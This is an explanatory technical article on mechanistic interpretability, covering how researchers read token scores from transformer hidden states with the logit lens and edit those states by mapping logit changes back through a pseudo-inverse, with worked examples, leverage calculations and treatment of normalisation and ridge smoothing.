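# Editing a transformer's hidden states through its output logits

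## Reading token scores from a hidden state

Editing a hidden state through its output logits is a technique for studying transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer its hidden state is a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning. A researcher can convert that vector into a list of scores, called logits, with one for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. The researcher then changes some of the scores, computes a vector that matches the changed list as closely as possible, puts that vector back into the network and runs the remaining layers. The effect on the output is evidence about whether the later layers depended on the edited information.

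### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network first looks up a vector for each input token in an embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, these vectors have 1,600 entries. Every layer then adds another vector to the one at each token position.

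Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the two parts of a layer in these terms. The attention part takes the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms them linearly, and adds a weighted mixture of the results to the current position. The MLP part (a small feedforward network) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$,

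$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

After the last layer $L$ the network normalises the hidden state, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Write hidden states as row vectors of length $d$ and let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then $W_U$ has $d$ rows and $V$ columns, one column per token, and apart from the normalisation the output scores are

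$$z = h_L W_U .$$

These scores are the logits. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's column, so it is large when the hidden state points along the column. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Changing one token's logit changes every token's probability. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Lowering the first logit by 2 changes them to about 49%, 49% and 2%, so the second token's probability quadruples even though its logit stays the same. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Ferrando and colleagues remark that logits have no absolute scale.

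### The logit lens

Every layer produces a hidden state of length $d$, so we can multiply any layer's hidden state by $W_U$ to get token scores. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) did this for the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and found that the resulting token lists often made sense. This method is called the logit lens.

The test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers the top-ranked tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of about the right type. Better candidates followed, and by the middle of the network the token that would finally come out on top usually ranked high already. After the fragment "an aut", some layers put "oreceptor" first before the network settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" the early favourite was "million", and the final output was a comma. (The real text continues with "billion".)

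A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undo the rotations later. This would leave its outputs unchanged, but the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

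Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make precise what the lens computes. If $F_k$ is everything layer $k$ adds to the stream, the final logits are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big]\, W_U ,$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. So it gives the prediction of a truncated network, one whose later layers add nothing. If those layers normally add something far from zero on average, the truncated network is a poor guide to the real one.

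The lens is a very poor guide for some models. On one passage, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. They also found that, averaged over much text, the lens favours certain tokens more than the final output does. This bias came to 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a linear map and an offset for each layer and applies them before $W_U$. It predicts the final output much better, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is a less faithful guide to when the model has completed its computation.

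### Why reading is not enough

Even where the lens works well, a high score doesn't show that later layers use the token. In the prompt "The nationality of the author of Misery is", the bridge entity, or unstated intermediate answer, is the author, Stephen King. If the lens ranks "King" near the top when applied to a middle layer at the last position, the network may have retrieved the author, with later layers then looking up his nationality. But it may instead have picked up a direct association between the book and America, with nothing in later layers depending on "King". The hidden state, and therefore the lens reading, could be the same in both cases.

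Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe something like the second case in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. They asked LLaMA-2-7B for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The bridge entity, association football, appeared in the lens, though more weakly than when the question named the sport outright. The model still answered "Italy" instead of England. Li and colleagues attributed this to a shortcut from the player to his own country.

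A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can regard $W_U$ as a probe whose classes are the vocabulary tokens. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state correlates with the property, but not that the model uses the property for its prediction. The logit lens is also limited because its scores cannot vary independently. In the largest GPT-2, it derives 50,257 scores from 1,600 numbers. A token may score high only because its column in $W_U$ resembles the column of a token that matters.

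A low score can also mislead. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs once and then begins again, stopping just before "plasma". The model correctly predicted the word, but the lens at the last position ranked it low until the very last layers. The information must have been somewhere in the network all along, since the model was able to copy the word.

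Changing the information in a hidden state and checking whether the output changes would settle whether the model uses that information. Belrose and colleagues argue for this standard and apply it to their own lens. If an edit to a hidden state doubles the lens's probability for "dog", the model's output should change in a similar way.

An intervention has two kinds of consequence, and it pays to write them down. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\Delta h$ to the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The later layers receive a different input and now add $F'_k$ where they previously added $F_k$. With the final normalisation left out, the output logits change by

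$$\Delta h\, W_U \;+\; \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (F'_k - F_k)\, W_U .$$

The first term is the direct effect, which travels along the residual stream to the output without any processing and can be calculated without running the network. The sum is the indirect effect, which passes through later attention and MLP layers. Sharkey and colleagues observe that unembedding a hidden state measures only its direct effect, and that finding the indirect effect requires a causal intervention or some other method.

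In the *Misery* example, lowering the score of "King" in a middle layer will tend to lower it in the output too. That drop comes mostly from the first term, so it reveals little about how the model arrives at a nationality. A fall in the probability of "American" is more informative, but only if the edit did not lower the logit of "American" directly. It may have done so, because $\Delta h\, W_U$ has an entry for every token in the vocabulary and few of those entries will be exactly zero.

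The most common alternative to a logit edit is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state, or the output of one component, with its counterpart from a different prompt. Patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" transfers everything that differs between the two prompts at that point, including differences the researcher didn't intend to transfer. It also requires someone to write the second prompt, whereas a logit edit only requires the researcher to name the tokens to change. However, the network produced the patched vector on some input, while an edited vector may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. In that case, a change in the output could reflect damage more than the loss of the targeted information.

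### The technique and where it came from

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model up to a chosen layer and read the logits $h W_U$ at a chosen token position.
2. Change some of them, for instance by lowering every token of "Stephen King".
3. Map the logit change back to a hidden-state change $\Delta h$, using the pseudo-inverse of $W_U$.
4. Replace $h$ with $h + \Delta h$ and resume the forward pass through the later layers.
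5. Compare the output probabilities with those of an unedited run.

The third step is awkward because a hidden state has $d$ entries while the logit list has $V$, a far larger number, so most logit changes do not correspond to any change in the hidden state. When the researcher reads the edited hidden state again, the achieved logit change therefore usually differs from the requested one.

The idea of converting between the two spaces comes from *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022). They observed that if a matrix $E$ takes hidden states to vocabulary scores, and $E'$ is a right inverse of it ($E E' = I$), then $h = (hE)E'$, so a hidden state can be converted to vocabulary scores and back without loss. (A right inverse exists when $d \le V$ and $E$ has full rank.) Dar and colleagues wanted to rewrite a model's weights as interactions between pairs of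 tokens so that a person could read them, rather than to edit hidden states. The first version of the paper, dated September 2022, reports that the pseudo-inverse worked badly for this purpose. People read only the top few tokens of a list, and under the pseudo-inverse those few represent the whole vector poorly. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of $E$ for reading instead.

They did use the true pseudo-inverse in an experiment on joining two models. They converted hidden states from GPT-2 medium to vocabulary scores, then converted those scores to hidden states for the smaller GPT-2 base. They passed these to the last three layers of that model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, without training the connection. Three of the 11 random seeds gave classifiers with roughly 70% accuracy when the models were joined at the top layers, compared with 50% for chance. This is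 weak evidence that useful information can survive conversion through vocabulary scores, and it suggests that it often doesn't.

In February 2024, Li and colleagues used the inverse for a causal test, suppressing the bridge entity's logits in two-step questions and measuring the probability of the final answer. In October, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, reused the test on another model, GPT-J, and wrote the third step as a least-squares problem. A month later, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used the same kind of mapping to steer generated text towards a topic by raising a token's logit. They acknowledge that the resulting hidden states may not be ones the model would normally produce, but they expect the edits to make sense anyway, because layers add to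 the residual stream and models seem to represent many concepts as directions in it.

The simplified formula $h W_U$ in the first step leaves out the final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Li and colleagues also leave normalisation out of their formula for the lens. Dar and colleagues omit it because, they argue, it changes a vector's magnitude but not its direction. This is true of the division, but the mean subtraction and the learned weights can change the direction. When Dar and colleagues projected hidden states instead of weights, they restored LayerNorm because it improved the results.

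Most of the omission can easily be repaired by folding the subtraction and the learned weights into $W_U$ and treating the offset as a constant added to each logit. The division is harder to remove because $\sigma$ depends on the hidden state. For a fixed hidden state, the division scales all the logits by the same factor, apart from the added constants, and so makes the probabilities more or less peaked. But a large edit to the hidden state can change $\sigma$ enough to rescale every logit, including those the researcher meant to leave alone.

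## Mapping a logit change back into the hidden state

A logit edit starts with a row vector $\Delta v$ that lists the change wanted in the logit of each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Most of its entries are zero, because the researcher wants to change only a few tokens' logits. The researcher chooses target values for those tokens and then finds the hidden-state change that comes closest to producing $\Delta v$.

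### Choosing the target logits

To suppress a token, Li and colleagues set its logit to the smallest value anywhere in the list and ask every other logit to stay where it is. If $S$ is the set of tokens in the bridge entity's name and $v$ is the list before the edit, the target list is

$$v^*_j = \begin{cases} \min_k v_k & \text{if } j \in S, \\ v_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the request is $\Delta v = v^* - v$. Zhang and colleagues state the same rule.

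Setting the token's logit to the minimum does more than delete the token, because the minimum is an extreme value. If the logits for LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 tokens followed a normal distribution at some layer, the smallest would lie about four standard deviations below the mean. A hidden state with no information about Stephen King would presumably give "King" an ordinary logit, close to what the token gets on unrelated text. A hidden state that ranks "King" last contains fairly strong information that the next word is not "King". The token's average logit at the same layer over unrelated prompts would be a more neutral target.

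The minimum also varies with the prompt and the layer, and so does the size of the requested change. The rule requires a bigger change where the logits are widely spread, so a stronger effect at one layer than at another may partly reflect a stronger edit. The same problem affects the control condition in both papers, which applies the rule to randomly chosen tokens. A bridge entity that appears in the lens output starts with a high logit, which has to fall further than that of a random token, which starts somewhere in the middle.

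To promote a token, Bhalla and colleagues set its logit to $\alpha$ times the largest logit. If the largest is 12 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the target is 18. They rejected a fixed target because the same number can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. They still had to tune $\alpha$ separately for each model and method.

Adding the same constant to every logit can also change the multiplier rule's effect, which is a weakness because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If 20 is subtracted from every logit in the example, the largest becomes −8 and the target becomes −12, so the rule now places the promoted token below the top one. The minimum rule avoids this problem because a constant shifts the minimum and every other logit equally. The multiplier rule can avoid it if the logits are first centred by subtracting their mean, because the largest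 centred logit is positive unless all the logits are equal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) centres logits in this way before measuring how much each layer of a model contributes to its output. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) also relies on differences between logits, using the fact that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is a linear function of the hidden state.

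When a name is longer than one token, researchers must choose which of its tokens to use. Some use only the first, but this makes "United Kingdom" and "United States" indistinguishable. Li and colleagues average the lens probabilities of all the tokens when they read a hidden state, and set all the tokens' logits to the minimum when they edit one. This can include too many tokens. The hidden state at one position feeds the prediction of the next token only, so the second half of a name may have had no raised score there to remove. If the bridge entity shares a token with the final answer, the edit also directly suppresses part of the answer. Bhalla and colleagues handled broad topics by picking ten tokens for each, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy" for religion, but they could not apply the logit lens this way to "write in French".

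### The least-squares map

Meeting a request exactly means solving $\Delta h\, W_U = \Delta v$, which has one equation per token and one unknown per entry of the hidden state. For LLaMA-2-7B, that is 32,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. The inversion paper just mentioned shows that about $d$ log-ratios are enough to recover a hidden state of length $d$, up to a fixed linear transformation. Fixing about 4,096 logit differences in LLaMA-2-7B therefore determines the other 28,000 or so. A request to change one token's logit and leave all the others unchanged can almost never be met exactly.

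The usual response is to minimise the total squared error,

$$\big\| \Delta h\, W_U - \Delta v \big\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta h$ to zero gives

$$\Delta h\, W_U W_U^T = \Delta v\, W_U^T ,$$

and if the $d$-by-$d$ matrix $W_U W_U^T$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$\Delta h = \Delta v\, W_U^T \left(W_U W_U^T\right)^{-1} .$$

The matrix that multiplies $\Delta v$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_U$, written $W_U^{+}$. The inverse in the formula exists when the rows of $W_U$ are linearly independent. When they are not, Li and colleagues use the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, which still exists and minimises the squared error.

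For a request that changes only token $j$, by an amount $c$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta h = c\, w_j^T \left(W_U W_U^T\right)^{-1},$$

where $w_j$ is the token's column in $W_U$. Without the inverse matrix this would be a plain step along the token's own column. Such a step also moves every token whose column points in a similar direction, and if many columns share a common component, it moves a large part of the vocabulary. The inverse matrix shrinks the directions along which the columns are large and stretches those along which they are small, which turns the step away from what the token has in common with the rest. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses a close relative, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, to compare concepts, with the aim that unrelated concepts come out at right angles. (Covariance subtracts the mean vector first, which $W_U W_U^T$ does not.)

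If the columns of $W_U$ barely vary along some direction, a small logit change can require a large hidden-state change in that direction. Bhalla and colleagues report that $W_U$ is often ill-conditioned in this sense, and they use a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which discards some directions.

Bhalla and colleagues map the whole edited list of logits, giving $h' = v^* W_U^{+}$, whereas Li and colleagues map only the change and add the result to the old hidden state, giving $h' = h + \Delta v\, W_U^{+}$. The results are identical with a full-rank matrix and exact arithmetic, because $v W_U^{+} = h W_U W_U^{+} = h$, but they differ with a low-rank inverse. When Bhalla and colleagues mapped an unedited list back, the hidden state changed by 0.005% of its length in Llama 2 7B, by 22% in GPT-2 small and by 52% in Gemma 2 2B, though the text generated from the altered states was about as coherent as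 before. In one of their examples of a successful edit on Gemma 2, which steered a sentence about holidays towards yoga, the total change was 60% of the original length, and much of that may have been reconstruction error rather than the edit. Mapping only the change avoids this error, because a zero change in the logits then leaves the hidden state exactly as it was with any inverse.

### A three-token example

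Take hidden states of length 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden state $h = (2,1)$ has logits $(2,1,3)$, so token 3 ranks first. The minimum rule lowers token 3's logit to the smallest logit, 1, which gives the target $(2,1,1)$ and a change of $\Delta v = (0,0,-2)$. No hidden state has those logits, because the third logit is always the sum of the other two.

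The formula needs

$$W_U W_U^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(W_U W_U^T\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $\Delta v\, W_U^T = (-2,-2)$, the hidden-state change is

$$\Delta h = (-2,-2)\cdot\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \left(-\tfrac{2}{3},\, -\tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The edited state is $(\tfrac43, \tfrac13)$ and its logits are $(\tfrac43, \tfrac13, \tfrac53)$. Token 3's logit has fallen by $\tfrac43$ instead of 2, and the logits of tokens 1 and 2 have each fallen by $\tfrac23$ when they should not have changed. Token 3 still ranks first. Its probability drops from 67% to 51%, while the requested logits would have lowered it to 21%.

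Part of the shortfall comes from holding tokens 1 and 2 at exactly 2 and 1, which is unnecessary because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. The hidden state $(0,-1)$ has logits $(0,-1,-1)$, which are the requested logits minus 2, so it gives exactly the requested probabilities. Subtracting the average column from each column of $W_U$ and the average entry from each entry of $\Delta v$, then applying the same formula, produces this state. The match is exact here because three tokens have only two independent logit differences and the hidden state has two entries to match them with. LLaMA-2-7B has 31,999 independent differences and only 4,096 entries, so an exact match is generally impossible. In the example, the new state is also three times as far from the original as the plain least-squares answer, which matters when later layers process it.

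According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 2.16.1 of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, centres the unembedding matrix by default when it loads a model. Some researchers will therefore centre the matrix without having decided to, and the same requested logit change can then produce a different edit from the one computed with the raw weights.

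Zhang and colleagues describe the least-squares problem in their main text but, for speed, use a simpler formula in their appendix. For a single token it amounts to

$$\Delta h = \frac{c}{\|w_j\|^2}\, w_j^T ,$$

where $c$ is the minimum logit minus the token's current one. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would raise the logit if added to the hidden state as described.) This is the shortest hidden-state change that moves token $j$ by exactly $c$. It pays no attention to the other tokens, apart from a compensating edit that Zhang and colleagues add for the final answer.

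For the same drop in the target logit, the least-squares formula changes the other logits less than the shortest-change formula does, but it moves the hidden state further. In the example, suppose the researcher wants token 1 to fall by exactly 2. The shortest change is $(-2,0)$, which also lowers token 3 by 2 and leaves token 2 unchanged. The least-squares direction, lengthened until token 1 falls by 2, is $(-2,1)$, which raises token 2 by 1 and lowers token 3 by 1. The squared changes to the other two logits add up to 4 for the shortest change and 2 for the least-squares one, while the squared lengths of the hidden-state changes are 4 and 5.

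### Requested and achieved change

How far a real edit falls short of its request follows from the formula by algebra alone. Reading the edited hidden state again gives an achieved change of

$$\Delta h\, W_U = \Delta v\, P, \qquad P = W_U^T \left(W_U W_U^T\right)^{-1} W_U .$$

$P$ has one row and one column per token, and its rank is $d$. It is symmetric, and $P^2 = P$ because the $W_U W_U^T$ in the middle of the product cancels one of the inverses. These two properties make $P$ an orthogonal projection. It maps any requested logit change to the closest one that a change in the hidden state can produce.

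If a researcher requests a change of $c$ in the logit of token $j$ alone, that logit changes by $c\,P_{jj}$ and the logit of every other token $i$ changes by $c\,P_{ij}$. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, so the average of $P_{jj}$ over the vocabulary is $d/V$. Li and colleagues give $d = 4{,}096$ and $V = 32{,}000$ for LLaMA-2-7B, which makes the average 12.8%. For a token with the average $P_{jj}$, a requested drop of 10 produces a drop of about 1.3.

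The side effects follow from the same properties. Since $P$ is symmetric and equals its own square, $\sum_i P_{ij}^2 = P_{jj}$. The squared achieved changes therefore add up to $c^2 P_{jj}$ over the whole vocabulary. Token $j$ itself accounts for $c^2 P_{jj}^2$ of this, which leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (c\,P_{ij})^2 = c^2\left(P_{jj} - P_{jj}^2\right)$$

for all the others. In the three-token example $P_{33}$ is $\tfrac23$ and $c$ is −2, so the formula gives $\tfrac89$, which matches two tokens falling by $\tfrac23$ each.

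The table applies these results to six models, for a token whose $P_{jj}$ equals the average. The last column is the square root of the summed squared side effects, divided by the change achieved in the target token.

| Model | Hidden state $d$ | Vocabulary $V$ | Average $P_{jj}$ | Side effects per unit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 12.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 50,400 | 8.1% | 3.4 |
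| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 3.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1,600 | 50,257 | 3.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 1.5% | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | about 256,000 | 0.9% | 10.5 |

Llama-3-8B's hidden states have the same dimension as LLaMA-2-7B's, but its vocabulary is four times as large, so an edit achieves on average a quarter as much of the same requested logit change. A low-rank pseudo-inverse reduces the achieved share further, because its rank replaces $d$ in the calculation.

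$P_{jj}$ for an individual token can be far from the average. In statistics, $P_{jj} = w_j^T (W_U W_U^T)^{-1} w_j$ is called the leverage of a data point, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A token with a long column in a direction that few other tokens use has high leverage, so a requested change to its logit is almost fully achieved. Close neighbours lower a token's leverage. If $k$ tokens have identical columns, $P_{jj}$ is at most $1/k$ for each of them, because any edit changes their logits equally. Adding a fourth token with column $(1,1)$ to the example lowers $P_{33}$ from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac25$. Vocabularies often contain several versions of a word, such as "King", "king" and "KING" with and without a leading space, and their columns may well be similar. Once the inverse is available, computing $P_{jj}$ takes only one small matrix product per token, so there is little reason to rely on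 the average.

When a request includes several tokens, their effects add, so token $j$ moves by $\sum_{i} c_i P_{ij}$, summed over the tokens in the request. In the four-token example, requesting a drop of 2 for token 3 alone lowers it by 0.8, while requesting the same drop for its twin as well lowers both by 1.6. Including every spelling of a name in the request should therefore bring the achieved change closer to the requested one, provided the spellings have similar columns.

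A researcher who needs to change one token's logit by exactly $c$ can also scale up the request to $c/P_{jj}$, without changing the direction. Among all hidden-state changes that move token $j$'s logit by exactly $c$, this scaled least-squares change has the smallest total squared side effects. (Minimising $\|\Delta h\, W_U\|^2$ subject to $\Delta h\, w_j = c$ gives the same direction, $w_j^T (W_U W_U^T)^{-1}$.) The side effects grow in proportion to the request. Lowering an average token's logit in LLaMA-2-7B by a true 10 requires requesting a fall of 78, and the square root of the summed squared side effects is 26. The tokens most like the target will take the largest share of these side effects, whereas an even spread over the 31,999 other tokens would change each logit by a barely noticeable 0.15.

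Bhalla and colleagues write that any $\alpha$ above 1 makes the chosen token the dominant one in the hidden state. This is true of the edited list of logits, but not necessarily of the hidden state computed from it. For example, if a token with average leverage in LLaMA-2-7B has a logit of 3 and the largest logit is 12, an edit with $\alpha = 1.5$ tries to raise the token's logit by 15 but raises it by only 1.9, to about 5. Even if the largest logit stayed at 12, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 6 for the token to take first place. That may be one reason $\alpha$ needs so much tuning.

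Li and colleagues check whether their edit disturbs the final answer's probability in the lens at the edited layer, and they name two possible causes. One is the softmax, which raises every other token's probability when one falls. They put this effect at about 0.00003. The other is numerical error in the computed inverse, which they say can slightly lower the answer's probability. But the exact solution can also lower it, because that solution includes the off-diagonal entries of $P$. If $P_{ij}$ is positive for the bridge entity and the answer, lowering one also lowers the other. Their correction, a second edit that restores the answer's logit, is reasonable whichever causes the drop.

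The shortfall also makes a failed test harder to interpret. If suppressing "King" in some layer leaves "American" as likely as before, the model may not have used "King" there, or the logit of "King" may hardly have moved. Reporting the achieved change alongside the requested one would help distinguish these cases.

### The final normalisation

The formulas so far leave out the final normalisation, as Li and colleagues do. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, include it in their definition of the logit lens. An edit computed by inverting one version of the lens will not produce the expected change in the other.

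Folding the linear parts of LayerNorm into $W_U$ gives a new matrix to invert. Let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, $D$ the diagonal matrix of learned weights (the gain), $\sigma(h)$ the standard deviation and $b$ the constant that the offset adds to each logit. Then

$$z = \frac{h\,\widetilde{W}}{\sigma(h)} + b, \qquad \widetilde{W} = C D W_U .$$

For RMSNorm, $C$ is the identity, $b$ is zero and $\sigma$ is the root mean square. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) do the same thing for each token, giving it one effective vector that already includes the gain and the mean subtraction. They then hold $\sigma$ fixed when working out how a small change in the hidden state affects the logits.

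With $\sigma$ fixed, the map from hidden state to logits is linear again apart from the constant, and the least-squares edit becomes

$$\Delta h = \sigma(h)\, \Delta v\, \widetilde{W}^{+} .$$

Leaving out $\sigma$ makes the edit the wrong size, and leaving out the gain points it in the wrong direction. The gain does not change the percentages in the table, because multiplying $W_U$ on the left by a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal only rescales its rows. The set of logit changes that a hidden state can produce therefore stays the same, and so does $P$.

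Mean subtraction changes $P$ slightly. LayerNorm ignores any constant added to all the entries of a hidden state, so $\widetilde{W}$ has rank at most $d-1$ and $\widetilde{W}\widetilde{W}^T$ has no inverse. The average leverage drops only from $d/V$ to $(d-1)/V$, but the explicit formula with $(\widetilde{W}\widetilde{W}^T)^{-1}$ fails. In floating-point arithmetic, it may return a huge, meaningless change along the direction that LayerNorm ignores, without raising an error. The Moore-Penrose version is therefore necessary for GPT-2 and other models with LayerNorm once the normalisation is folded in.

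A researcher who holds $\sigma$ fixed still has to choose which hidden state to compute it from. McGrath and colleagues use the last layer's hidden state from an ordinary run, because they want to measure each layer's contribution to the actual output. A researcher who wants to produce a given change in the lens at layer $\ell$ should use $\sigma(h_\ell)$ instead. If the last hidden state is four times as large as the one at layer $\ell$, the edit's direct effect on the output logits will be a quarter of the change in the lens.

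Holding $\sigma$ fixed is an approximation, since the edit itself changes the size of the hidden state. If $\sigma'$ is the value after the edit, the true logits are

$$z' = \frac{\sigma(h)}{\sigma'}\left(z - b + \frac{\Delta h\, \widetilde{W}}{\sigma(h)}\right) + b ,$$

so that, constants aside, the whole list shrinks or grows by the factor $\sigma(h)/\sigma'$. In the three-token example with RMSNorm and all gains equal to 1, $\sigma$ is 1.58 before the edit and 0.97 after it:

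| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Probability of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.90 | 55% |
| After, with $\sigma$ held fixed | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 45% |
| After, with $\sigma$ recomputed | 1.37 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 51% |

The edit shortened the hidden state, and normalisation scaled it back up. As a result, token 1's logit, which falls when $\sigma$ is held fixed, ends up higher than it was before the edit.

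Under RMSNorm, moving a hidden state along its own direction cannot change the normalised logits, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels any change in length. Only the part of $\Delta h$ at right angles to $h$ affects them. In the example, nine-tenths of the edit's squared length lies along $h$, which is why normalisation removes so much of it. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, most edits should be much closer to a right angle with $h$. A researcher can check the result by recomputing $\sigma$ after the edit and reading the logits again. If they are still too far from the target, the researcher can apply the formula to the remaining gap.

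A large edit changes the scale even if it is at right angles to $h$. A right-angle edit half as long as $h$ raises $\sigma$ by 12%, which shrinks every logit, apart from its constant term, by about 11%. This makes the lens probabilities more even, so it tends to lower the probability of the top-ranked token, even if that token is unrelated to the edited one.

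## Limiting side effects by smoothing and compensation

A logit edit can do damage by moving the logits of tokens that the researcher meant to leave alone, or by pushing the hidden state away from anything the later layers normally receive. The pseudo-inverse minimizes the total squared error in the logits but does not limit the length of the hidden-state change. An edit can therefore look correct through the logit lens and still disturb the network badly.

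Bhalla and colleagues saw signs of such a disturbance. They measured the length of each hidden-state change relative to that of the original state, and had Llama 3.1 8B grade the resulting text for coherence. Even their smallest logit-lens edits lowered the grades significantly. The size of a change can't fully explain the lower grades, and its direction seems to matter too, because mapping unedited logits back into Gemma 2 2B produced a 52% change but left the text about as coherent as before.

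Smoothing damps the inverse map so that it moves the hidden state less. Compensation adds a further edit that repairs one particular logit. "Smoothing" is a loose label borrowed from statistics, and Bhalla and colleagues instead describe a low-rank pseudo-inverse. Li and colleagues call the repair "re-checking", while Zhang and colleagues call it "compensation".

### Strong and weak directions of the unembedding matrix

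The singular value decomposition shows where large hidden-state changes come from. It breaks $W_U$ into as many as $d$ pairs, each made up of a direction $a_k$ in the hidden state and a pattern $b_k$ of changes across the vocabulary, both of length 1. Moving the hidden state one unit along $a_k$ changes the logits by $s_k$ times the pattern $b_k$, and the number $s_k$ is a singular value of $W_U$. The directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the patterns, so a map from logits back to hidden states can handle each pair separately. It takes the amount of $b_k$ in the request and multiplies it by some factor $g(s_k)$ to get the step along $a_k$:

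$$\Delta h = \sum_k g(s_k)\,(\Delta v \cdot b_k)\, a_k .$$

The pseudo-inverse has $g(s) = 1/s$, which exactly cancels the matrix's factor of $s$. If $s$ is 0.1, one unit of the pattern therefore requires ten units of hidden-state change. A requested change to a single token's logit usually contains a little of every pattern, including those of weak directions.

Taking big steps in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output may be a bad idea. Information stored there hardly changes the next-token scores, so a trained network might use these directions for anything that later layers need but that should not appear in the output yet. This is a guess, and the reconstruction errors that Bhalla and colleagues report give some evidence for and against it. If truncation caused the 52% error in Gemma 2 2B, the discarded directions held about 27% of the hidden state's squared length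 ($0.52^2 \approx 0.27$), which is a lot for directions with so little effect on the scores. But the text stayed coherent without that 27%, so fluent writing, at least, did not depend on it.

Ridge regression is the standard statistical treatment for weak directions. It adds a penalty on the length of the hidden-state change and minimises

$$\big\|\Delta h\, W_U - \Delta v\big\|^2 + \lambda \,\|\Delta h\|^2 ,$$

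where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the researcher picks. The solution is

$$\Delta h = \Delta v\, W_U^T \left(W_U W_U^T + \lambda I\right)^{-1} ,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix, and in terms of singular values $g(s) = s/(s^2+\lambda)$. This factor never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, however weak the direction. The matrix in brackets always has an inverse, so ridge also avoids the breakdown that occurs when a researcher folds LayerNorm into $W_U$ and the rank drops to $d-1$.

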